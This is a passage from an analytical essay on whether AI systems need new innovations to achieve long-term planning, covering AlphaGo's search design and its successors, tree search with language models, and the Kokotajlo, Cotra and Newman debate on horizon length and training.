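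They then trained models of different sizes and found that the benefit of replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the largest scale they considered, which was that of 2023, they estimated that this change produced a gain of about 350-fold. Balancing model size against training data more effectively produced a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains the team could account for.

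That result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), so small errors in the measured trend could change the total a great deal. The gains accounted for also fall short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and many small innovations might explain the gap. That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a team including Besiroglu and Erdil, which found hardly any sign of improvements that grow with scale. But that study fitted statistical models to published results, while Gundlach and colleagues ran direct comparisons, which are better evidence on this point.

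The speedrun doesn't contradict them. Its contestants started with a transformer and worked only at one small scale, so neither of the two large changes could have shown up there. Both findings fit a history in which a rare change of design is followed by many small improvements. Progress in other fields has looked smoother. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that algorithms for chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem had mostly improved in small increments.

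The way developers worked may also explain why the large changes were so large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found algorithms that bring gains at large scale because they were expanding their computing power at the time. If so, gains were concentrated in two changes because of what developers were looking for, and a search for other things could produce a different pattern.

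All these studies measure efficiency, where one improvement can often make up for a missing one. A speedrunner who had never thought of Muon could still have lowered the record in other ways. According to the many-innovations view, long-term planning is different, because an agent that lacks one necessary ability will fail however good its others are. The speedrun shows that many small advances can add up to a large one, but it isn't evidence that any one of them was necessary.

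The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a timeline model on the opposite assumption. The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's premise that AI progress depends on accumulating insights, which are fundamental advances that improve capability without using more resources. This separates ideas from computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the history of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 scale and several hundred at 2023 scale. Much of its value came from larger training runs, but a count of insights would have included it only once, in 2017.

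## What AlphaGo shows about adding planning to a neural network

Newport expected developers to make language models plan by combining them with a different kind of system. A similar combination had already worked in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's neural networks could quickly suggest a plausible move, and a separate search procedure worked out where the moves would lead.

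Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the two networks that made the search manageable. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

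The team trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted the copy's weights so that it won more often. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position from each game.

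During a game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each had four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree. At each position, it picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, and the policy network gives each possible next move a probability.
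3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the winner from there. A much faster and weaker move predictor also plays the game out to the end, which is known as a rollout. AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. **Backup.** The program updates Q for every move on the path it followed.

The bonus is

u = 5 × P × √T / (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the total for all moves from the same position. Suppose the program has tried move A 80 times and move B 19 times, with P at 0.5 and 0.2. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, their average results are 0.10 and 0.05. The bonus is about 0.31 for A and 0.50 for B, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has looked better so far. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

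Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and playing the resulting versions against one another. They report strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
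| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search with both networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Full system | 2,890 |

Search without the networks was slightly weaker than the policy network without search, but the full AlphaGo system was nearly 1,400 Elo points stronger than either. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of search, because it uses a policy network trained only to imitate human players. A copy improved by reinforcement learning beat that network in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 points. But the imitation-trained network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

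### Where the parts came from

Most of these parts were at least several years old. Rémi Coulom published Monte Carlo tree search, the basic form of the simulation method above, in 2006, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an influential rule for selecting moves the same year. Neural networks were predicting expert Go moves by 2008, and two groups reported in late 2014 that deeper networks did much better. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs learned from self-play in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to reach master level at backgammon in the early 1990s.

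Researchers had combined tree search with learned components before AlphaGo. The strongest Go programs of 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search with a move predictor trained on expert games, and Sylvain Gelly and David Silver had added a learned value function to such a search in 2007. But those learned components were simple formulas over patterns of stones, and the programs reached only strong amateur level. AlphaGo used deep networks both to predict moves and to evaluate positions.

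Getting the deep networks to work took further inventions. At first, the team trained the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When the team instead used only one position from each of 30 million self-play games, the error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on training positions. The networks were also far slower than the old formulas, so the team designed a search that continued while the networks were still computing.

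### Simpler and stronger successors

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games and the rollouts, merged the two networks into one, and made search part of training. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would pick. Training therefore adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which makes the next search stronger.

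After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 using its network alone. By the usual formula, that gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although nobody could play enough games to check this.

Without search, the network rated 3,055, nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 and used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion Fan Hui. So training had transferred much of the benefit of search into the network's weights, but searching again during play still made it far stronger.

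Some of the improvement came from network design rather than search. An architecture borrowed from image recognition added more than 600 points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

Later in 2017, AlphaZero used one generic algorithm to learn chess and shogi as well as Go, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its search still relied on a program that applied the rules to determine which moves were legal, what position each move would produce and when the game was over.

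MuZero learned a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. One turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers will change after a possible move, and the third predicts good moves, the eventual result and any immediate reward. Training only requires the numbers to support accurate predictions, so they don't have to describe the board. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, and it beat the best earlier method on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

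### One innovation or many

How many innovations computer Go needed depends on when the count starts. By early 2015, researchers had tree search, deep move prediction and self-play. A forecaster who thought one large step remained, using deep networks to guide the search, would have been about right, and that step took less than a year. Most observers expected a longer wait, and Silver and colleagues note that a win against a professional was thought to be at least a decade away.

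In 2005, someone forecasting progress in Go would have had to wait ten years for tree search, deep networks that trained reliably and the hardware to run them. AlphaGo is therefore a good precedent for the few-breakthroughs view of language models only if their missing parts already exist. If some don't, language models are more like Go programs in 2005.

Removing a part shows how much one system depends on it, but another design might not need it, so these measurements can easily lead us to count too many requirements. Removing rollouts from the 2016 program lowered its rating by 713 points, and its policy network was trained entirely on human games. A forecaster might reasonably have listed both rollouts and human games as requirements for superhuman Go. But AlphaGo Zero used neither and was rated about 2,000 points higher than the version that beat Fan Hui.

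Every simplified version of AlphaGo kept search guided by a deep network that was trained on the results of its own play. DeepMind reached this simple design in stages. For the match against Lee Sedol, the team had already begun to train the value network on AlphaGo's own games and to repeat the process with each stronger version. Silver and colleagues describe this as an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero. The simple design therefore came partly from work on the complicated one, which is the kind of dependence that the many-innovations view predicts.

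### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero also revived a 2008 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into the architecture of a mind could make an enormous difference. Hanson expected progress to come mostly from a large stock of knowledge and specialised tools, built up by many people and firms.

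In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate because it used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet became stronger with a simpler design and only days of training.

Hanson answered in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science had long produced simple, general tools, such as sorting methods and linear regression, that outperform people at particular tasks. He argued that these many tools had not brought anyone close to general intelligence, because most practical problems require complicated combinations of them, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed.

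Over the next two years, nearly the same algorithm mastered chess, shogi and dozens of video games, which supported Yudkowsky on one point. But these were all games, and general-purpose systems came instead from language models, which first learn from an enormous body of human writing. That is the sort of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Hanson's objection therefore still stands against using AlphaGo Zero alone to predict how many ideas open-ended work requires.

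### What Go supplies and most work doesn't

Go has four properties that made AlphaGo's method practical, and the dental practice's website lacks all of them in full.

| | Go, as AlphaGo Zero played it | MuZero | The dental website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | The rules give the exact result of every move | A learned model predicts what matters about the result | Nobody can compute how patients will react |
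| Reward | A definite win or loss at the end | A definite result or score, which may arrive during play | Partly a matter of judgement, and months late |
| Available moves | A known list in every position | A fixed list, but the search learns which moves are possible | Any command, message or piece of text |
| Practice | 29 million games in 40 days | Up to 20 billion frames of each Atari game | One practice with real patients |

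MuZero did away with only the first of these, the exact simulator, and only for looking ahead; it still had to practise in the real game. It trained on 20 billion frames of Atari, which at 60 frames a second is more than ten years of continuous play. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but scored much lower.

The learned model also had limits. In Go, it was good enough that MuZero played better with longer searches, up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari, which would matter because looking further ahead helps only while the predictions remain good.

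MuZero also modeled each action as having a single outcome, and it didn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. An agent that asks the receptionist about double bookings faces both difficulties, because she might give any of several answers and the agent can't see what she knows.

### Attempts to repeat the step with language models

In June 2023, Hassabis told WIRED that Gemini, the language model DeepMind was then developing, would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. Other researchers soon tried versions of the same idea.

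In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built the search entirely in scaffolding. Each position in their tree consists of the task and the agent's actions and observations so far. The language model typically proposes five next actions, the environment returns the result of each, and the model then scores the new positions. The score is also higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which it can read during later attempts.

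The method needed no training and improved results on every task tested. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 57% to 84% and GPT-4's from 80% to 93%, though a simpler method that retried after reflecting on its errors had already reached 91% with GPT-4. On 50 simulated shopping tasks, it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 28% to 38%, compared with about 60% for human experts.

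With tree search, accuracy rose from 32% to 63% on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The environment told the agent whether each answer was correct, which a real client couldn't do. But repeated guessing doesn't explain the whole gain, since 250 separate attempts without a search tree reached only 42%. The model's own scores mattered most. Without them the search reached 37%, while without the written reflections it still reached 58%.

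The search also has to return to earlier positions and try something else. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy for many language tasks, because software can restore the earlier text, but not always possible. An agent working on the website can restore yesterday's code but can't unsend a message to 400 patients.

Smaller models gained from search too. The Decoder's *AI that defeated humans at Go could now help language models master mathematics* reported that a tree search over successive revisions of an answer raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 2% to 12% on hard competition problems. But models of that generation had much room to improve, and later ones do far better without an external tree search.

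Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind came closer to AlphaGo's original design in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network with Gemini's architecture on written records of chess and three other board games. Given a chess position and a move, the network can write out the new position, list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning. It therefore replaces both of AlphaGo's networks and the programmed rules of the game, with at least 99.5% accuracy on the team's chess tests.

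The researchers then tried two kinds of search. In external search, ordinary software builds the tree and calls the network at each new position. The network's chess rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. In internal search, the network trains on written-out search trees and learns to write one itself in a single run of text. In one example, it first ranked an ordinary move highest, wrote out what would follow from its top three choices, and then switched to the only winning move. It played better when it wrote larger trees.

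A gain of 286 points is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different games and rating scales. Some of the difference is probably due to how Schultz and colleagues trained their network. It learned to judge chess positions from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that itself searches far ahead, so it already had some of the benefit of search before it did any of its own.

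Stockfish also supplied reliable scores for millions of unfinished games. Open-ended tasks lack such scores, and Schultz and colleagues say that designing good value functions for general conversation is still an open question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem in January 2025. Its report on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists a method inspired by AlphaGo among its unsuccessful attempts. The team divided answers into steps, used a value model to guide a search over those steps, and trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. They hoped that better models would lead to better searches, as in AlphaGo Zero.

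The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports two obstacles to using AlphaGo-style search to train a language model. Text allows vastly more continuations than chess, and when the team limited how far each branch could expand, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. It was also hard to train a value model that judged individual steps well, so repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the results. The paper adds that search could still help when the model answers, and that the team's failure didn't prove the approach impossible. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with reinforcement learning that scored finished answers, without an external search tree.

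These results suggest that the search procedure needed for planning is already available. Engineers have known how to build one since 2006, and Zhou and colleagues added it to an existing model without any training. The harder problem is judging whether half-finished work is going well. In Go, this could be learned from millions of practice games because each ended in a definite result. For a three-month project, a team would need either a similar supply of results or another source of good judgement, and a language model's general knowledge might provide part of that judgement.

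In March 2026, ten years after the match in Seoul, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that he still expected the combination of Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised tools to be critical for AGI. He said that the latest Gemini models already used some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but didn't specify which techniques.

The closest descendants of AlphaGo that Hassabis describes work in fields where a computer can check the result. AlphaProof, which combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search, looks for formal mathematical proofs, and AlphaEvolve looks for more efficient algorithms. He doesn't explain how a similar system would score a project whose results nobody can check for months.

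## The argument that existing methods are enough

DeepSeek got a model to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers, without AlphaGo's search tree. Forecasters who think existing methods are enough expect long-term planning to arrive in much the same way. In their view, a pretrained network already has most of what it needs, and further training will teach it to apply that over months instead of minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for this in the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted and in the comments below it. His argument has roughly four premises:

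1. Pretrained models already hold most of the knowledge that long tasks require.
2. They lose coherence on long tasks because developers haven't trained them on long tasks.
3. A small amount of training on long tasks, added to a large amount on short ones, will fix this.
4. The remaining work is engineering, and AI laboratories will do it.

If all four claims are true, long-term planning needs no new idea. The claim that a small amount of training on long tasks is enough matters most, because training mainly on long tasks could be vastly more expensive.

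### What pretrained models already know

A model trained on thousands of discussions of appointment systems doesn't have to learn on the job that two patients may want the same slot. Cotra called this knowledge "ancestral memory" in the debate, and expected it to make up for much of the models' weakness at learning new things.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, went further in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought GPT-4 was already smart enough to do a decent share of many people's jobs, but was like an employee who had started five minutes ago. He cited METR's tests of agents built on the same pretrained model. Their success rate was 5% with that model alone, 20% with the post-training GPT-4 had received by its release, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. Since the pretraining hadn't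 changed, the model probably had much of the necessary knowledge from the start.

But a new employee becomes useful by learning things in her first month that nobody could have taught her beforehand, and Cotra thought models were bad at this. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had impressed people by translating a sentence into French after a few examples in its prompt, but Cotra pointed out that it already knew both languages and had learned from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 could learn some new games, but she still considered it far worse than people at learning. Her workaround was to have the agent write the lessons of its experience in a file.

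The software engineer Steve Newman, replying to Kokotajlo in the comments, doubted that knowing how to code gets a model very far in software engineering. He compared GPT-4 to a robot that is good with a chisel but may not soon sculpt as well as a human artist. Kokotajlo answered that he saw every day at OpenAI how such work gets done, that coding was a significant part of it, and that many of the parts GPT-4 couldn't do looked achievable within a few years. Newman could hardly check this, and Kokotajlo said he couldn't go into detail without seeming to leak his employer's secrets.

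The first premise is plausible for general knowledge, which is most of what a programmer learns before taking a job. It can't hold for details of a particular job, such as the fact that half of this practice's patients are over eighty and book by telephone. An agent has to learn these details during the job and still be using them two months later.

### Why agents lose coherence

Kokotajlo said that models drift off course in long chains of thought because "they weren't trained to have trains of thought". He gave the same explanation for their trouble debugging complex code. He pointed to chatbots as a precedent. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were poor at answering questions until developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers. After some tinkering, a hundred million people were using the result.

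The precedent is weaker than it looks. Internet text contains many examples of people answering questions, so the extra training mostly had to bring out behaviour that the model could already imitate. The same text contains far fewer complete records of someone working through a three-week project, including the failed attempts.

An agent designed without adequate memory would also lose track of the dental website, so lack of practice isn't the only possible cause. Erdil expected lost coherence to remain a problem in 2030, along with poor debugging and poor intuitions about which research to pursue. Kokotajlo asked him why everything the laboratories tried before then would fail, a fair question because Erdil predicted a lasting defect without naming its cause. In a later comment, Erdil wrote that AI had generally moved faster than he expected, and he cut his median estimate of the time until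 remote jobs are automated from 40 years to 30. One reason he didn't cut it further was that he thought coherence over long contexts had improved only about as fast as before.

Newman did name a source. He thought that models lacked long-term memory and a way to work by exploration, which means trying an approach, learning from it and going back. He knew the usual workarounds, such as retrieval, in which software finds stored text that seems relevant and adds it to the context window, and prompting the model in a loop, as AutoGPT did. He considered these rigid, old-fashioned programming, which tends to work badly in messy situations, and saw no reason to believe they could handle a week-long project.

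Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on both memory and exploratory work, but he thought that what Newman saw as hacks might work well enough after a few years of tinkering. He said he would admit he had been totally wrong if there was no significant progress on either within four years (by late 2027).

Newman's charge of brittleness fits the agents of 2023 well, because their programmers decided in advance when to save a note and when to look one up. It applies less well to a model that practises with its notes during reinforcement learning. Such a model can learn to write down the reason for Thursday's change to the dates, because attempts that leave it out tend to fail later. But it will learn this only from tasks long enough for the missing note to matter, so this reply to Newman depends on how much long-task training an agent needs.

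### The horizon-length hypothesis

Cotra had proposed an answer in a 2020 report that estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). The report compared the computation needed with that of the human brain. One of its main uncertainties was the effective horizon length. In Cotra's definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, this is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. She measured it in subjective seconds, or seconds of the model's own experience.

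Someone balancing a broom on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped. Someone running a company may wait months to find out about a decision. According to the horizon-length hypothesis, a model needs much more computation to learn the second kind of task, because each lesson takes so much more experience. In simplified form, the training computation is

C = F × D × H,

where F is the computation for one subjective second, D is the number of training examples and H is the horizon length in seconds. If D stays the same, a horizon a million times longer makes training a million times more expensive.

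Nobody knew which H was right, so Cotra used short, medium and long values, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Another variant assumed that a single example took several years of experience. Kokotajlo says Cotra gave most weight to the medium and long horizons.

He replied that D doesn't have to stay the same. Most training could use short tasks, with long ones as a "cherry on top". He imagined a model that had learned from 100 trillion predictions of what happens in the next moment, and claimed that it would probably need at most 100 million more tasks lasting a million seconds each. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, or seven 40-hour working weeks.

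The table compares his mixture with the alternatives, assuming that each next-moment prediction covers one second.

| Training | Number of examples | Total experience in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Long tasks only | 100 trillion | 100 million trillion |
| Kokotajlo's mixture, at its maximum | 100 trillion short, 100 million long | 200 trillion |

At this maximum, only one example in a million is long, but together the long examples contain as much experience as the short ones. His proposal would therefore double the compute needed for training, whereas using only long tasks would multiply it by a million. Even if he underestimated the number of long tasks needed by a factor of a hundred, the mixture would still take about ten thousand times less compute than training on long tasks alone.

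A small amount of training on long tasks could help a lot if tasks of every length require the same skills. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he expected AI systems to acquire "agency skills", such as planning and adapting, that would carry over from hour-long tasks to year-long ones. Noticing that one is stuck, for example, is useful on the first afternoon of a project and in its fifth month.

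Other lessons may not appear in short tasks. A programmer learns to distrust clever shortcuts by having to change the code six months later, but an hour-long exercise ends before a shortcut does any harm. Kokotajlo's mixture includes long tasks that could teach this. Whether 100 million of them would be plenty or far too few is an empirical question, and he offered his figures as an illustration without deriving them from measurements.

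### How Cotra moved towards Kokotajlo

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2050 to 60% and gave 35% by 2036, partly because she thought short-horizon training might be enough. In the 2023 debate, she said that training language models on short horizons, plus tinkering, looked to her like "the default" route, whereas in 2020 it had been one of several.

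Her reason for changing her mind limits how much the change supports Kokotajlo. She had wanted long-horizon training mainly because she thought a model would need it to become good at learning very new things. She came to think that an AI could transform the world without that skill by speeding up AI research, where results come quickly and the work resembles what developers train models to do. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. Training would give the system the right instincts to be superb at machine-learning engineering, but it would adapt to unfamiliar work less well than a person.

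Cotra conceded that AI research may not require much long-horizon training. This is a narrower claim than saying that a little such training will produce a good planner for any project. A dental practice, for example, needs a planner that can handle situations it wasn't trained for. Kokotajlo could reply that automated AI researchers would soon build one, but then existing methods would have produced only the researchers, who would still have to invent whatever was missing.

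The dates she forecast in 2020 were too late, but that doesn't refute the horizon-length hypothesis either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that her model underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). That mistake would have made her dates too late whichever horizon length was right.

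### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner argues that models are "hobbled", as a mathematician would be if she had to blurt out the first answer that came to mind. Chain of thought removed that restriction, and he estimates that it alone was worth more than a tenfold increase in training computation on mathematics and reasoning problems. He calls such improvements "unhobbling", and his other examples include training on human ratings, scaffolding, tools and longer context windows.

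In 2024 he saw three main steps between chatbots and agents that could work like a remote colleague. Models needed to absorb an employer's documents and history, use a computer as people do, and think for much longer. To measure the third step, he converted tokens into working time, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week. Hundreds of tokens correspond to a few minutes of work, and millions to several months. GPT-4 could use only hundreds effectively before it went off course. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to catch its errors, make plans and search through possible solutions, because it already had most of the raw abilities.

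The conversion measures only how much thinking an agent does. An agent can use a million tokens repeating the same steps without making progress, as agents in 2023 often did. AI Futures Project describes experiments in which people usually did better on a hard task when they had more time, whereas the scores of AI systems levelled off on tasks beyond their horizon. More tokens help only if the model has learned to use them, which is the ability in dispute.

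In his argument about unhobbling, Aschenbrenner expects small changes to bring large gains, but he also warns that developers were running out of internet text and that pretraining would stall "without something new". He describes the missing piece as an equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play. By his account, progress depended on several pieces of engineering and one research problem whose solution he couldn't yet identify. RL on chains of thought, which arrived later in 2024, is a plausible candidate for that solution. A forecaster who considered it new at the time should classify unhobbling as a one-innovation view rather than a view that no innovation is missing.

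### Where the long tasks would come from

Newman's best argument was that language models had improved so quickly because there was a huge amount of text to train them on, and that nothing comparable exists for chains of thought that last days or weeks, or for debugging complex code. He expected laboratories to work hard on this problem and eventually solve it. But he thought they would need some new techniques, and that finding, refining and scaling these up would probably take until after 2027. He wasn't confident that it would take until after 2030. He also suspected that debugging complex code requires such a varied mix of exploration and reasoning that only an AGI could do it well.

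Kokotajlo replied by asking Newman what he would try if he were running a laboratory determined to build AGI first. Newman granted that he could probably think of something.

Developers could try reinforcement learning, which can train a model on a three-week programming task without a transcript of how a programmer did it, as long as there is a reliable way to score the result. This makes the shortage of such transcripts easier to overcome, though good tasks with reliable scores are scarce too.

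*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed a way to get them. Two of the three had earlier been sceptics. Besiroglu had told Patel that several major capabilities might be missing, and Erdil had predicted the longest wait in the 2023 debate. The three founded Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

Before GPT-3, developers took a pretrained model and trained it further for each task. GPT-3 had learned from such varied text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues argue that RL is still at the earlier stage, because developers train models in a small number of specialised environments and the resulting skills transfer poorly. They expect agents trained in thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to new tasks.

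They use DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how much RL training work is needed. It trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years without a break. Using as much computation for RL as leading laboratories then used for pretraining would require roughly a thousand times as much work, or about 6,000 years. They round this up to 10,000 years, about as much human work as went into Windows Server 2008.

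That budget is small compared with Kokotajlo's illustration. If every task lasted a million seconds, 10,000 years would cover about 316,000 tasks, some 300 times fewer than his maximum of 100 million. The same budget would cover nearly 88 million one-hour tasks. A laboratory on this budget therefore has to choose between many short tasks and far fewer long ones, and the plan works only if skills transfer well between tasks of different lengths.

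Most of the tasks would come from what Barnett and colleagues call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Software is abundant, and a computer can check the copy against the original. To copy a large program, the model would also have to follow instructions exactly, recover from its own mistakes and maintain quality over work that takes people months. Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests are hard to write and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly.

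The comparison with GPT-3 is weakest on variety. GPT-3's training text covered almost everything people write about, whereas replication tasks all involve writing software to match a fixed target. Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of a program shows that agents can do large jobs of this kind, but not that they can decide what a client needs.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be the last new paradigm, because excellent coders may still be poor at high-level management and at planning outside software. They call it a bridge to the next paradigm. In their terms, long software projects need one innovation and long-term planning in general needs at least two. This is closer to what Besiroglu told Patel than to Kokotajlo's view. Someone who counts only new training algorithms would not count replication training as an innovation, since only its tasks are new.

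### Whether laboratories will finish the work

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that experts have a poor record of predicting what deep learning can't do. He expected the enormous investment in AI to overcome obstacles such as inefficient learning from data once they began to hold up progress. He still gave a 10–20% chance of a long plateau.

Newman had asked why nobody had shown even one language model completing a substantial software project under friendly laboratory conditions, if only tedious work remained. Kokotajlo answered that more than tedious work remained. He thought that even a century of tinkering with the models of 2023 wouldn't let them replace 99% of remote jobs, though it might yield about ten times more economic value. He compared the situation to the internet in 2000, when the hardware could already support many companies that took years to appear. The engineering in his argument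 therefore includes training better models as well as building products around old ones.

Cotra agreed with much of this but doubted his dates. She warned that seeing how something could be done is a poor guide to when it will happen, which is the point of Hofstadter's law. She suspected that even half the advance from one GPT model to the next had taken hard work in many areas. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to assume that some laboratory would always enthusiastically take the fastest route. He thought lack of conviction might hold the laboratories back over the next five years as much as lack of computing power.

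He doesn't rule out new ideas either. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* quotes him as estimating perhaps an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. He thinks such a breakthrough could speed up progress but isn't necessary for it.

By 2026, forecasts on this side of the dispute had become very bold about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of the year, AI systems will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on such tasks, meaning they would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. It puts the 90% horizon at only hours or days, so the same systems would still fail about one in ten tasks of that length. With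 a constant failure rate, the 90% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or more than three months if the 50% horizon were two years.

A commenter on the forum version of the post thought the true horizon on such tasks might be only a few days or a week. Several people can search for security flaws in different parts of a program at once, for example, so adding up their hours makes the task look longer than it is.

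Investment is likely to remove obstacles fastest where a computer can check the results. Laboratories can test an agent's copy of a program against the original millions of times overnight, and they have good reason to keep improving at such tasks. But to find out whether an agent's booking system reduced missed appointments, they would have to wait three months and then work out how much of the change was due to other causes, such as the weather.

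## The argument that something new is needed

More money speeds up research only where researchers already know roughly what to try. Several prominent researchers doubt that the field knows this for long-term planning, for different reasons. Hassabis and LeCun each name what they think is missing. Erdil thinks something important is probably missing and nobody has named it yet. Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI researcher, thinks language models don't generalize far enough beyond familiar situations. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, and refuting each would take different evidence.

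### World models and hierarchical planning

In his January 2026 conversation with Kantrowitz, Hassabis named four abilities that current systems lack: continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said it was not yet clear whether scaling up known ideas would produce them, but if pushed, he would bet that one or two big innovations were needed.

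For planning, he thinks the remedy involves a world model, which predicts what actions will lead to. He said that current systems don't know how to make plans like spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He sees the beginnings of a world model in Google's video generator Veo, which can produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic footage and so must have learned something about how liquids and objects behave. But progress on predicting how water pours may not help much with predicting how patients will respond to reminders over three months.

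Hassabis's argument assumes that agents fail at long plans because they lack these abilities, and that known methods won't provide them. He gave little evidence for the second assumption and said only that he leans toward it. If an agent built with known methods ran a year-long project well, that would refute him about planning, though not about the rest of AGI.

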